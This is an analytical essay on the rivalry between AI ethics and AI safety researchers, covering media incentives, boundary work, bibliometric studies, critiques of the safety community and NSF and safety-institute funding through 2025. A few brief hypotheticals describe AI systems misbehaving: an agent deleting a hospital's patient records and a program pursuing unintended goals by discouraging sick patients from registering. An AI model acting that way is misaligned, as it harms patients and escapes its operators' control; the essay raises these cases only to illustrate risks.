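News coverage creates the opposite incentive. A reporter covering a letter signed by thousands of experts needs someone who disagrees with it, and a flat rejection makes a better story than a discussion of probabilities. Reuters ran a story about Gebru, Bender and Mitchell's objections to the pause letter. The jumps in followers that Grunewald found are consistent with the same incentive. Swoboda and colleagues say that critics of existential risk make their case in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces and seldom in academic journals. This could be because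 journalists reward dismissal more than peer reviewers do, or because the critics think the idea is too weak to deserve a paper.

So the field and its best-known members may have different interests. AI ethics could lose attention to existential risk while the few scholars whom reporters call for a rebuttal become better known. Those scholars would then be right to say that the topic harms their colleagues, even though it brought them part of their own audience.

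The publicity for Jecker and colleagues' paper made a moderate argument sharper. The paper ends by taking existential risk seriously, but the University of Washington's press release, *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, leads with the complaint about distraction and omits that conclusion. In the release, Jecker suggests that media outlets looking for clicks prefer distant disaster, but a university press office looking for coverage also has reasons to favor some stories over others. She says that technology leaders should not lead ethics debates because they have a conflict of interest. The release then quotes her praising a partnership between her university and one in Japan, in which Amazon and Nvidia were investing, which shows that conflicts of interest are easier to see in other institutions than in one's own. Nothing suggests that this money influenced the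 paper, which the journal had accepted a month before the release.

A summit invitation is a different kind of reward, because governments tend to invite people who will discuss the agenda they have set. A critic who thinks the agenda is absurd has to stay away or sit through the discussion politely. Richards was open to a compromise on the wording of the 2023 statement, and said he would have supported it if it had only asked researchers to consider extinction, without making extinction a global priority.

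Critics at Bletchley Park spoke out despite the pressure to be polite. The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League were all on the government's list of participants. In a joint statement published in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, all three told governments to "do better than today's discussions suggest". The signatories objected that treating a narrow section of the industry as the main experts on AI would give it still more power.

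## Which disciplines count as expert on AI risk

When campaigners at Bletchley Park objected to treating a narrow section of the industry as the main experts on AI, they were disputing what kind of knowledge governments need. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's patient records, a machine learning researcher will want to know why training produced a system that would do this. A lawyer will ask who approved its use, and a sociologist may ask why the hospital had already dismissed the clerks who would have noticed. Machine learning researchers are the experts if the risk from AI is mainly a problem of controlling capable machines, but social scientists and lawyers are if it is mainly a problem of institutions and power. In that case, social scientists and lawyers can expect more of the committee seats, university posts and students.

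Social scientists and lawyers concerned with the standing of their disciplines have at least as much reason to redescribe existential risk in their own terms as to dismiss it. They have some reason to play it down because it sounds like a problem of controlling machines. But a political scientist who explained extinction as the outcome of an arms race between companies, or a lawyer who traced it to gaps in liability law, would be claiming the largest subject in the debate for their own discipline.

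### Boundary work

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, gave sociologists the term "boundary work" for this kind of dispute. It refers to scientists' efforts to give science a good public image by contrasting it with other activities. Boundary work helps them win authority and jobs, deny both to people they call pseudoscientists, and keep politicians out of their research.

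One of Gieryn's examples is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London when Britain had few paid posts for scientists. The British government would ask the Church to call days of national prayer against cattle plague or cholera, and when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid in 1871, clergymen credited prayer. Tyndall supported a proposal to test this by having the nation pray for one hospital and comparing its death rate before and after, but nobody ran the experiment. His other rivals were engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs seemed to have been developed without scientific research. Gieryn observes that scientists can describe their work as empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, and tend to choose whichever description best separates them from their current rival.

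Tyndall had a professional interest in discrediting the clergy, and he was still right to doubt that prayer cures typhoid.

On the safety side, who counts as an expert depends on what "AI safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simple definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They find that safety researchers and their organisations often talk as if the field covered only catastrophes from future systems. On that narrow usage, someone who stops a hospital's software from neglecting black patients is not working on AI safety. The difference matters a good deal once governments set up institutes with "AI safety" in their names. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who are philosophers, prefer the broad definition, which would let AI ethicists claim the name without changing their views. The narrow usage also has an innocent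 explanation, which is that specialists in loss of control need a name for their work and were using this one before governments took an interest.

The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* is a good example from the critics' side. This chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, treats forecasts of AGI as beliefs that need explaining, and explaining why groups believe things is a social scientist's job. The chapter also offers evidence that anyone can check, such as a press report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI by the $100 billion in profits it would bring in. That press report is good evidence that companies use the term for commercial purposes, but it has no bearing on whether people could control such a machine.

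### How often the fields confront each other in print

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also write about boundary work, or disputes over who is doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics. They sorted 3,555 papers, up to July 2025, into four modes of engagement with the other field. Their count is the best available measure of how often researchers have such disputes in their papers.

| Mode | What the paper does | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
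|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Ignores the other field or mentions it in passing | about 96% | about 95% |
| Radical confrontation | Discusses the other field in order to discredit it | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Puts the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing their disagreements | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) |
| Critical bridging | Discusses the disagreements and looks for problems the fields share | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) |

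About a quarter of the ethics papers mention AI safety, while 40% of the safety papers mention AI ethics. Among the papers that mention the other field, 5.5% of the ethics papers are confrontational, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers. But the 26 confrontational ethics papers appeared over seven and a half years, or three or four a year, and the ethics conferences published nearly as many papers meant to bridge the two fields.

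The confrontational category also covers more than papers that dismiss existential risk. Only 14 of the 32 confrontational papers across both fields addressed the theme of anticipating catastrophe. Some questioned whether anyone can combine people's conflicting values into a single goal for an AI system.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a language model, scored the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted scores of 3 and 4 as high. A confrontational paper is one that scored high for engagement with the other field but low for integration, meaning how far it combines the two fields' concerns. They measured their own agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If two raters agree on 80% of papers and chance alone would give 60%, kappa is 0.5, because 80% is halfway between 60% and 100%.

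The first kappa was mediocre, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The revised scores raised it to 0.68 and 0.62, but the people checking the model had already seen its reasons, so the higher figures are not independent evidence that it was right.

Errors in the large disengaged group would matter most. The two researchers checked 100 of the nearly 3,400 papers that the model had first put there. Even if the model had got all 100 right, a sample of that size would not rule out an error rate of about 3%. That would be roughly 100 misclassified papers, three times the number of confrontations they found.

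The scale also doesn't capture casual dismissal. A paper on facial recognition with one scornful sentence about people who fear killer robots would score 2 for engagement and count as disengaged, because it mentions the other field without discussing its positions. About 370 ethics papers mention AI safety but count as disengaged, and nobody has reported how many of those mentions are dismissive. The count is therefore good evidence that ethicists rarely argue at length against the safety field in these papers, but much weaker evidence about what they say in passing.

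Kasirzadeh works at both Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, funded her share of the work. The paper recommends bridging the two fields, and a company that employs people in both might well prefer them to cooperate. Her tie to Google is a better reason for caution about the recommendation than about the counts, because she and Gyevnár have published their scores and code, and anyone can redo the sorting.

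Ethicists also dismiss existential risk in journals, as well as in interviews and podcasts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite two papers as examples of ethicists' confrontation. One of them, by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, appeared in First Monday, a journal outside the two conferences in their ethics sample. First Monday is peer-reviewed, so peer review alone does not keep such arguments out. Social scientists and lawyers publish much of their work in journals and books that the count leaves out. The incentives for books also differ, because a publisher needs a thesis short enough for the cover, whereas a conference reviewer can reject a paper that claims more than its evidence supports.

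The same caution applies to the safety researchers' six confrontational papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not cover social media or forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where safety researchers do much of their arguing and can freely dismiss ethicists.

### Whether silence is dismissal

Safety researchers fail to discuss bias and discrimination almost as often as ethicists fail to discuss extinction, so treating silence as dismissal would mean that safety researchers dismiss those harms too.

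Bo and colleagues have some direct evidence of what less outspoken researchers think. They surveyed specialists about four possible harms from AI, including human extinction. The specialists rated extinction and biased decisions as higher risks than the other two. Technical researchers, governance researchers and those who study AI in its social setting largely agreed on how severe the risks were, but governance researchers expected the harms as a whole to arrive sooner.

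Bo and colleagues' result shows that a social scientist who never writes about extinction may still take it seriously. But they recruited mainly from a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, and a scholar who thought the subject absurd would be less likely to attend. The result is therefore a poor guide to how common that is.

An author who surveys all the harms of AI and leaves out loss of control has made a judgement about it, whether or not the author defends that judgement. So has an author who surveys AI risk and leaves out discrimination. Omissions from narrower papers are weaker evidence of dismissal, so counting omissions only in surveys of harm, policy reviews and course reading lists would measure silent dismissal much better than counting them in every paper at a conference.

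### Who writes with whom

A related claim is that AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, leaving 6,442. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined two people in the same field.

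The 83% of co-author links that stayed within a camp should be compared with the roughly 51% that would have done so if the same people had picked their co-authors at random. This baseline is calculated from percentages in Roytburg and Miller, who report that 73.5% of the links involving safety researchers stayed within safety and 68.2% of those involving ethics researchers stayed within ethics. Those percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two.

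Part of the remaining gap comes from how Roytburg and Miller labelled people. They assigned authors to camps by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors look more alike simply because they share at least one paper. Someone with only safety keywords cannot be linked to someone with only ethics keywords, because their joint paper would contain a keyword from one side or the other, which would then count for both authors. Every link between the camps must therefore involve at least one of the 2,328 authors, about half the total, whose papers contain both kinds of keyword. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among the authors, but this also removes the built-in resemblance between co-authors, so the test cannot distinguish that resemblance from a real preference for one's own camp.

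Roytburg and Miller also write that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, but their detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so the dependence on a few people has almost nothing to do with the divide between safety and ethics. In most sciences, a few prolific people connect everyone else.

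The study's best evidence of a real divide is the number of steps between authors. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random. But the figure was even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%, which suggests that the ethics field is more scattered than closed.

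Roytburg and Miller did not run the same calculation on another pair of specialties, such as computer vision and machine translation, so their study cannot show whether any two specialties would produce similar results. The concentration of bridges would probably be much the same, and so might a fair part of the 83.1%. Their sample also comes mostly from machine learning and language processing conferences, with only 1,349 papers from the two main ethics conferences, so it provides very little evidence about the lawyers and sociologists claiming authority over AI risk.

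### The critics' case against the safety field

Some critics who want governments to consult different experts have tried to say what is wrong with the present ones. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the AI safety community's epistemic culture, a sociological term for the habits by which a community decides what it knows. They describe how ideas about existential risk spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The announcement of a talk by Ahmed at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, adds that members of this community have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and so have a continuing say in the debate.

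A minister who hears the same warning from a company, a professor and a think tank may count it as three independent opinions, even if all three advisers learned it in the same place. Their agreement should count for less, as it should among critics who share a funder and a circle of friends.

Ahmed and colleagues described the safety community in detail and chose not to explore parallel communities in depth. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that a comparable study of AI ethics is largely lacking. AI ethics has its own conferences, and a few foundations pay for much of its best-known work, so a sociologist might find a similar culture there. The people best trained to study epistemic cultures mostly work on the critics' side of the dispute, which may be why only the safety community has been studied this way.

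Some people close to the safety field accept part of the criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. One technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that safety researchers probably have "some prejudice" about traditional academia, which they do not think produces much good research.

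Gebru objects to the influence of money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members give priority to existential risk. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) argued that the movement was driving the research agenda in AI and creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Gebru was writing when the movement's best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, was in disgrace after the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange.

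The sums were large for the time. According to GISME's *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, Open Philanthropy gave $80 million in 2021 for work on risks from advanced AI, compared with $30 million for the Against Malaria Foundation. The charge about a race also has some support. Bankman-Fried had put about $500 million into Anthropic, which was founded by people worried about AI safety and now builds some of the most capable AI systems. No one knows whether the race would have been slower without Anthropic.

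The idea that donors set the research agenda has less support. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, compares grants with publications and concludes that funding and research almost never arrive at the same time. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had about $1 million in recorded grants and about 37 times the scientific attention that this sum would predict. The comparison is seriously incomplete, because AI companies pay for a lot of interpretability research through salaries. According to the same analysis, government funding has exceeded philanthropic funding since around 2023. Gebru's description of a field living on one movement's donations may have been fair when she gave it, but it is now out of date.

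Gebru and the philosopher Torres went further in the First Monday paper. They coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for a bundle of movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority. According to DAIR's page for the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they asked how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and concluded that the values behind it grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the argument for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Eugenicists in the early twentieth century tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. A later wave hoped to do so with genetic engineering and other technology, and Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in that wave. They accuse the people building AGI of using the language of safety to avoid accountability.

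A present-day claim's shameful origins are poor evidence about whether it is true. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also developed correlation and regression, which fairness researchers use to find bias in hiring software. The fear of losing control of machines also has other origins, and it predates effective altruism by half a century. *Contesting AI Safety*, a Tech Policy Press essay critical of the safety field, cites a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who worried that more capable machines would come to dominate people.

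In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label tells us anything, since it covers both people who are trying to build AGI as fast as possible and people who want to stop them. Torres offers an answer in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which says that the divide between AI's boosters and its doomers makes sense only in light of their common origins. Even if this is true, it doesn't help a government decide whether to halt a training run, because the government needs to know which side is right about the system being trained.

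Gebru and Torres have a better argument that does not depend on history. They say that engineers can test a system built for a defined task but cannot properly test one that is supposed to do everything. Testers now check general systems for particular dangerous abilities, but this only partly answers the objection because they cannot list every use in advance. Many safety researchers would also accept Gebru and Torres's argument. Gebru makes this argument as an engineer, whereas the one about eugenics requires a historian's expertise. Tyndall made a similar shift, describing science one way when he contrasted it with religion and another way when he contrasted it with mechanics.

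### What careers reward

Evidence about academic careers is thin. The most useful comes from Bo and colleagues, who ran a survey and interviewed 17 specialists about the obstacles to research with human participants. On a scale from 0 to 4, survey respondents rated harm to their careers at only 0.93 on average and difficulty in publishing at 1.0, compared with 2.6 for lack of time.

A few people faced severe career pressure. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared about improving benchmark scores and achieving AGI, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the work look like an ordinary AI doctorate. A researcher in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to think she was there only as a woman doing "'woman' research". Cost also favors computational work over studies with people. One interviewee put the cost of a computational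 paper at under $1,000, while another had to give up a planned $300,000 experiment with people.

These accounts show how an adviser's lack of interest can discourage social science methods in a computer science department, even without a rule against them. None of the published accounts describes a penalty for believing or doubting that AI could cause extinction, so applying the study's findings about pressure on methods to opinions about existential risk is conjecture. The people who agreed to an interview were also probably more interested in research involving people than most.

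In the critical disciplines, the conjecture would be that peer review rewards dismissing extinction risk. If a young sociologist of technology submitted an article arguing that extinction deserves serious study, reviewers who have spent years arguing that companies exaggerate what AI can do might find it credulous. A colleague who mocked the same fear might get a kinder review, and then citations from people who already agree. This is plausible, but nobody has compared how such articles fare in review or how their authors fare on the job market.

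In computer science, the rewards may favour accommodation. Bo and colleagues did most of their recruiting at a conference where, a governance researcher told them, "the safety groups have money and presence". They also note that industry papers tend to attract more citations than university papers, so computer scientists have good reason to work on the same topics as the large laboratories. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power, make the stronger claim that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" appear to limit what can be said in mainstream computer science publications (quoted in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*).

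Burrell and Metcalf, who both have ties to Data & Society, discuss criticism of the industry. A computer scientist could dismiss extinction risk without offending anyone in industry, and might please some people there. Sara Hooker's 2023 account of researchers who felt marginalised for discussing existential threats is also evidence against the idea that computer science generally rewards accommodation. Things have probably changed since then, but nobody has repeated the observation systematically.

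As a simple first check, a researcher could use Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's published scores to compare citations of the 26 confrontational ethics papers with those of the 21 bridging papers from the same conferences, adjusting for year of publication. Because the groups are small, this would reveal only a large difference. A better study would also record each author's department, which the published analysis does not break down, and test whether the same kind of paper is cited more in law or sociology than in computer science.

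Disciplinary standing does not explain the list of prominent critics well. If it did, we would expect the loudest dismissals from sociologists and lawyers, who lose authority if AI risk is a problem of controlling machines. Alex Hanna is a sociologist, but Gebru, Blake Richards and Thomas Dietterich are computer scientists, who would count as experts on either view of AI risk. Emily Bender's discipline may have its own stake, because linguists lose some of their authority over language if a program trained on text can master it without their theories. The list may also reflect reporters' preference for rebuttals from people who know how the systems work, in which case there could be many sceptical sociologists who haven't been quoted.

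## Government money for AI safety and for AI fairness

In 2023 the British and American governments set up institutes for AI safety, and the American government also opened a grant programme for it. This gave AI ethicists a financial reason to treat catastrophic risk as a legitimate concern. A scholar of biased software who described her work as safety research could apply for more grants, and her employer might be able to join a government consortium. This incentive weakened in 2025, when both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names and the American government turned against fairness research as well.

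### Two programmes at the National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds university research, has run a programme for AI fairness and another for AI safety, and outside donors paid part of the cost of both. Amazon contributed to the fairness programme, Fairness in AI, which NSF opened in 2019. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) announced the safety programme, a partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy.

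| | Fairness in AI | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
|---|---|---|
| First call for proposals | 2019 | February 2023 |
| Parts of NSF involved | Computing and social science | Computing only |
| Planned budget | $7.6 million for the first round | $20 million over two years |
| Size of a grant | $750,000 to $1.25 million in the first round | Up to $1.5 million |
| Awards | 34 in three rounds | 11 in the first round |
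| Main requirement | A fairness problem and a new computational method | A precise definition of safety and rigorous evidence that the system meets it |

The fairness programme was more open to social scientists, but not on equal terms. NSF expected the lead researcher to have expertise in computer science, and every project had to "show computational innovation". A sociologist who wanted to study why a city had bought a policing tool would have needed a computer scientist to lead the project and an algorithm for the team to build. NSF said in 2022 that some winning teams included social scientists. One project planned to test whether better explanations would help young people and juvenile justice officials understand the scores that predict reoffending.

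NSF also promised in the 2019 call that the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". That aim suits a company that sells AI but fits poorly with research concluding that nobody should use a particular system. Amazon had no say in which projects won grants, but it had regular contact with the winners, since NSF held two meetings a year for grant holders, one of them in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. NSF official Erwin Gianchandani named exposure to industry as one of the benefits for students, according to the CCC Blog, which is run by a consortium of computing researchers.

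Applicants to the safety programme had to say exactly what they meant by safety, list the conditions under which it would hold, and test it. One of the failures NSF wanted to prevent was a system "competently achieving unintended objectives". For example, a hospital program might shorten the waiting list by discouraging sick people from registering. Safety researchers call this the alignment problem, and many of them fear that a far more capable system could fail in the same way with catastrophic results. The programme description doesn't mention extinction, and applicants didn't have to believe it was a risk. But Open Philanthropy, which gave $5 million, a quarter of the planned budget, filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

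A fairness researcher could have applied, because NSF listed criminal justice and medicine among the relevant uses. She might have offered a guarantee that a court's software would never wrongly label members of one racial group as dangerous much more often than members of another, even if the population of defendants changed. She would have had no such guarantee to offer if her main finding was that judges ignored the software.

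In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Most are about robots, vehicles, power grids or general methods for controlling such machines. Only the project shared by the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Illinois mentions bias and discrimination, and only Harvard's has the long-term safety of generative AI in its title. An ethicist who called fairness work "safety" would therefore have competed with control engineers, who were much better placed to win.

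### Who won the money

The fairness programme's third and last round is the easiest to check, because Amazon's research website, Amazon Science, names all 39 investigators in its list of the 2022 awards. NSF's announcement of the first safety awards names only universities, but other pages name some of the investigators. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) names three at the University of Pennsylvania, and Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, names three more. CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled machinery, lists the leaders of two grants that began in October 2024, one on testing self-driving cars and one on systems that learn.

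None of these eight safety researchers is among the 39. Harvard, Pennsylvania and Illinois won money from both programmes but, judging by the names, through different people. Someone may still have won money from both, since the comparison leaves out 21 earlier fairness grants and most of the safety teams. The Harvard project and the one that mentions bias would be the first places to look for an overlap.

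Press reports put each programme at about $20 million. NSF planned to spend that much on the safety programme, but the fairness programme probably cost more. Its first round had a budget of $7.6 million, and NSF awarded up to $9.5 million in the last. A total of $20 million would therefore leave $2.9 million for the 11 projects that NSF (2021) announced in between, or about $260,000 each, which is roughly a third of the minimum award in the first call.

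Amazon's share is harder to determine. The amounts Amazon Science lists for the 13 grants in the last round total about $6.3 million, well below the $9.5 million. According to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, NSF's award listings leave out Amazon's contribution. If Amazon Science copied its figures from those listings, Amazon paid for about a third of the round.

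NSF published the safety call on 27 February 2023, more than three weeks before the date on the pause letter. The open letters therefore can't have prompted this funding, though they may have affected later spending. The money may not have come from fairness research either, since NSF's partnership with Amazon had finished its three rounds. Still, a researcher looking for grants that spring would have found a safety programme open and the fairness programme closed. In January 2024 NSF gave her an alternative to relabelling her work when it opened a programme on the responsible design of technology, with money from the Ford Foundation and others. Applicants did not need to mention safety.

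### Seats at the safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. The British institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million. The American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million in its first full year.

The American institute could offer access through a consortium of more than 200 organisations, which it launched in February 2024 to help develop guidelines and tests. OpenAI, Google and the Center for AI Safety joined, as did Data & Society, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which work mainly on present harms. NIST had invited people with skills in "AI safety", "responsible AI", "AI fairness" and "socio-technical methodologies", among other things, so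 these groups could join without recasting their work as AI safety.

The consortium did not pay its members, who signed a type of research agreement under which a federal laboratory can lend staff and equipment but cannot give money. A small non-profit would have used its own staff time to attend, and in return it could comment on a draft standard before the public saw it. Joining an institution built around catastrophic risk is a form of accommodation, but it is weak evidence that anyone had changed their mind, because an organisation that thought the institute had the wrong priorities had an obvious reason to take part.

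In May 2024 the British institute promised £8.5 million in grants for "systemic" safety, meaning research on what happens to hospitals, financial markets, elections and other parts of society as they come to depend on AI. A study of how deepfakes affect trust in the news fitted this description well. The first round offered up to £200,000 per project, and social scientists could apply. The scheme is the clearest case of public money rewarding social research for entering the safety field, though it rewarded applicants for their choice of subject and did not require any particular view of how likely extinction was.

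### Whether ethicists borrowed the word or already owned it

In a July 2023 editorial in *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued for including social scientists. Nelson is a sociologist who had run the White House science office. They argued that technical safety work alone could not deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could. Such an approach treats the software, its users and the organisations around them as one system. They also argued that no group of experts should decide alone which risks count or whose values a safe system should follow.

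In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The model cannot distinguish a marketing department from a fraudster, so training cannot make it refuse only the fraudsters. Somebody has to watch what happens to the email afterwards. Researchers at DeepMind had proposed something similar in October 2023, with tests at three levels. For a medical chatbot, they would check whether it gives the right dose, whether patients follow its advice, and how the health service is affected when millions of people use it.

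This shows that tests on a model alone are not enough, but not that social scientists know how to stop a capable system from escaping control. The email example is much weaker there, because the danger would come from the model itself. Lazar and Nelson's conclusion also favours people with their own training, because a philosopher and a sociologist have a claim on safety budgets if safety is partly a social question.

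A suspicious reader might conclude that ethicists began calling their work "safety" to get funding. Another explanation is that they had long believed safety was their subject and objected when a narrower group took over the name.

For the people who made the argument in public, the dates favour the second reading:

- Charles Perrow, a sociologist, published a famous study of accidents in nuclear plants and other complex systems in 1984. Bo and colleagues count his work among the sources of AI safety and AI ethics alike.
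- Inioluwa Deborah Raji, known for her audits of face recognition, and Roel Dobbe presented a paper at a 2020 workshop that compared a standard list of AI safety problems with real accidents. They concluded that the field needed a broader, socio-technical vocabulary.
- Nelson's White House office published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, and its first principle was "Safe and Effective Systems".

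All three came before the safety institutes and NSF's safety call. Lazar's record supports the same conclusion. Weeks before the editorial, he had co-written the essay that ranked extinction below more urgent risks, so he claimed the word "safety" without giving up that ranking.

But the dates only clear people who left a published record. They are little help in judging the many applicants who added "safety" to a proposal in 2024, and even people who have held a belief for years can voice it more loudly when a funder starts to pay for it. A student in technical safety research, interviewed by Bo and colleagues, came close to recommending relabelling. The student suggested that studies of how people use computers would appeal more to safety researchers if the people writing them tried "aesthetically changing" the terms and the stated motivation. Nobody in the published interviews admits to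 having followed this advice. The closest case is the doctoral student who planned to make social research look like ordinary AI work, but that student wanted to satisfy an adviser rather than a funder.

Safety researchers can also borrow from the other field. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", their term for adding a few human participants to a study so that it looks valid. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a similar habit in both fields, where researchers invoke the other side's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities. Funders who ask for "sociotechnical" proposals should expect to see both practices.

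Some researchers with little to gain also support part of Lazar and Nelson's argument. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett and colleagues, 2025) summarises a February 2025 meeting at the University of Pennsylvania between engineers funded by NSF's safety programme and other safety researchers. It describes safety as fairly clear for robots but "less well-defined" for chatbots and for systems that recommend treatments to doctors, where its meaning depends on the context. Engineers who concede this are inviting other disciplines to compete for their grants, so their testimony on this point deserves more weight than a sociologist's. The agenda they drew up still consisted of theory, methods and tools.

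### The reversal of 2025

On 14 February 2025, twelve days before that workshop, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The new scope dropped bias but covered other present harms, such as fraud and abuse, as well as future dangers.

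The United States went further. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent members of its consortium a new agreement that removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". The agreement covered only work for the consortium, and members could study what they liked elsewhere, so accounts that describe it as an order to stop using the words overstate it. Still, it clearly signaled what officials wanted to hear. In June the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

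President Trump ordered agencies in January to end spending connected with diversity and equity, and in April NSF announced that it was terminating awards that did not match its priorities, including those on diversity and on misinformation. It cancelled well over a thousand, most of which had nothing to do with AI, and a federal court later ordered it to restore those at the University of California. The language used in earlier fairness awards would now have made similar research vulnerable. One of the 2022 grants, for example, paid a team at the University of Connecticut to detect false health information that "disproportionately hurts minority groups". A new proposal in those words would have conflicted with NSF's priorities on both diversity and misinformation.

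Nelson, who sat on the National Science Board, which oversees NSF, resigned in May 2025 rather than go along with the changes. In an article for Time, she objected that the board could no longer do its job and that political appointees could overrule the experts who had vetted grant applications. She gave up influence by leaving, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that she had taken up "safety" to get closer to power. However, her complaint was about the government's treatment of science and had little to do with extinction.

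Technical safety research fared rather well in 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House told NIST to remove diversity, misinformation and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, but it also recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. By mid-2026 the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, and NSF were preparing such a programme, called AI Forge, according to Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications. The company expected grants of about $750,000 to $3 million, open only to universities, for projects of up to a year. Resistance to attack was one of the programme's main subjects, though NSF had excluded such research from its own safety programme in 2023.

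"Safety" was therefore a useful label for about 15 months, from the institutes' creation to the British renaming. An ethicist who adopted it in 2024 to reach public money would soon have needed to change it to "security". Some ethicists could accurately use that label too. In October 2024, AI Now published a paper led by Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, on the military use of general AI models. MacArthur gave AI Now a grant for work on national security more than a year later, and Gebru's funding had also come after the work.

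Dismissing existential risk did not bring in government money either. In 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, mocked the predictions of "doomers" in terms that several AI ethicists might have used. But he wanted less regulation, and the same administration was cancelling research on bias. A critic who echoed him would have pleased officials, but they had no intention of funding her work. Gebru's opinion of extinction risk was much the same before, during and after the period of government safety funding, so public funding is a poor explanation for it.

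The reversal gave the two fields a common opponent. When Congress considered blocking the states from regulating AI in the summer of 2025, groups worried about catastrophe and groups worried about discrimination both campaigned against the idea, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. Neither side had to change its view of extinction, because state laws on deepfakes, hiring software and the largest models were all at stake. Institutions also had a reason to avoid the quarrel between safety and ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that doing so can protect an institution's funding from political polarisation, which would have appealed to a university that had just lost federal grants.

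### A conference for both fields

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, in the week before the AI Action Summit. It belongs to neither field, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite it as a sign that some researchers are trying to bring safety and ethics together. Attending is an easy way for an ethicist to accommodate the safety field, since it takes only a few days and may lead to a collaborator with a grant.

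Bo and colleagues found most of their participants in 2026 through this conference. Of the 93 people they surveyed, 77 placed themselves in more than one research area, so many attendees probably already moved between disciplines. Technical researchers worked with other disciplines least often. One social researcher said that attempts to bring the fields together "didn't quite work this year", and argued that social scientists should approach safety researchers instead of waiting for an invitation.

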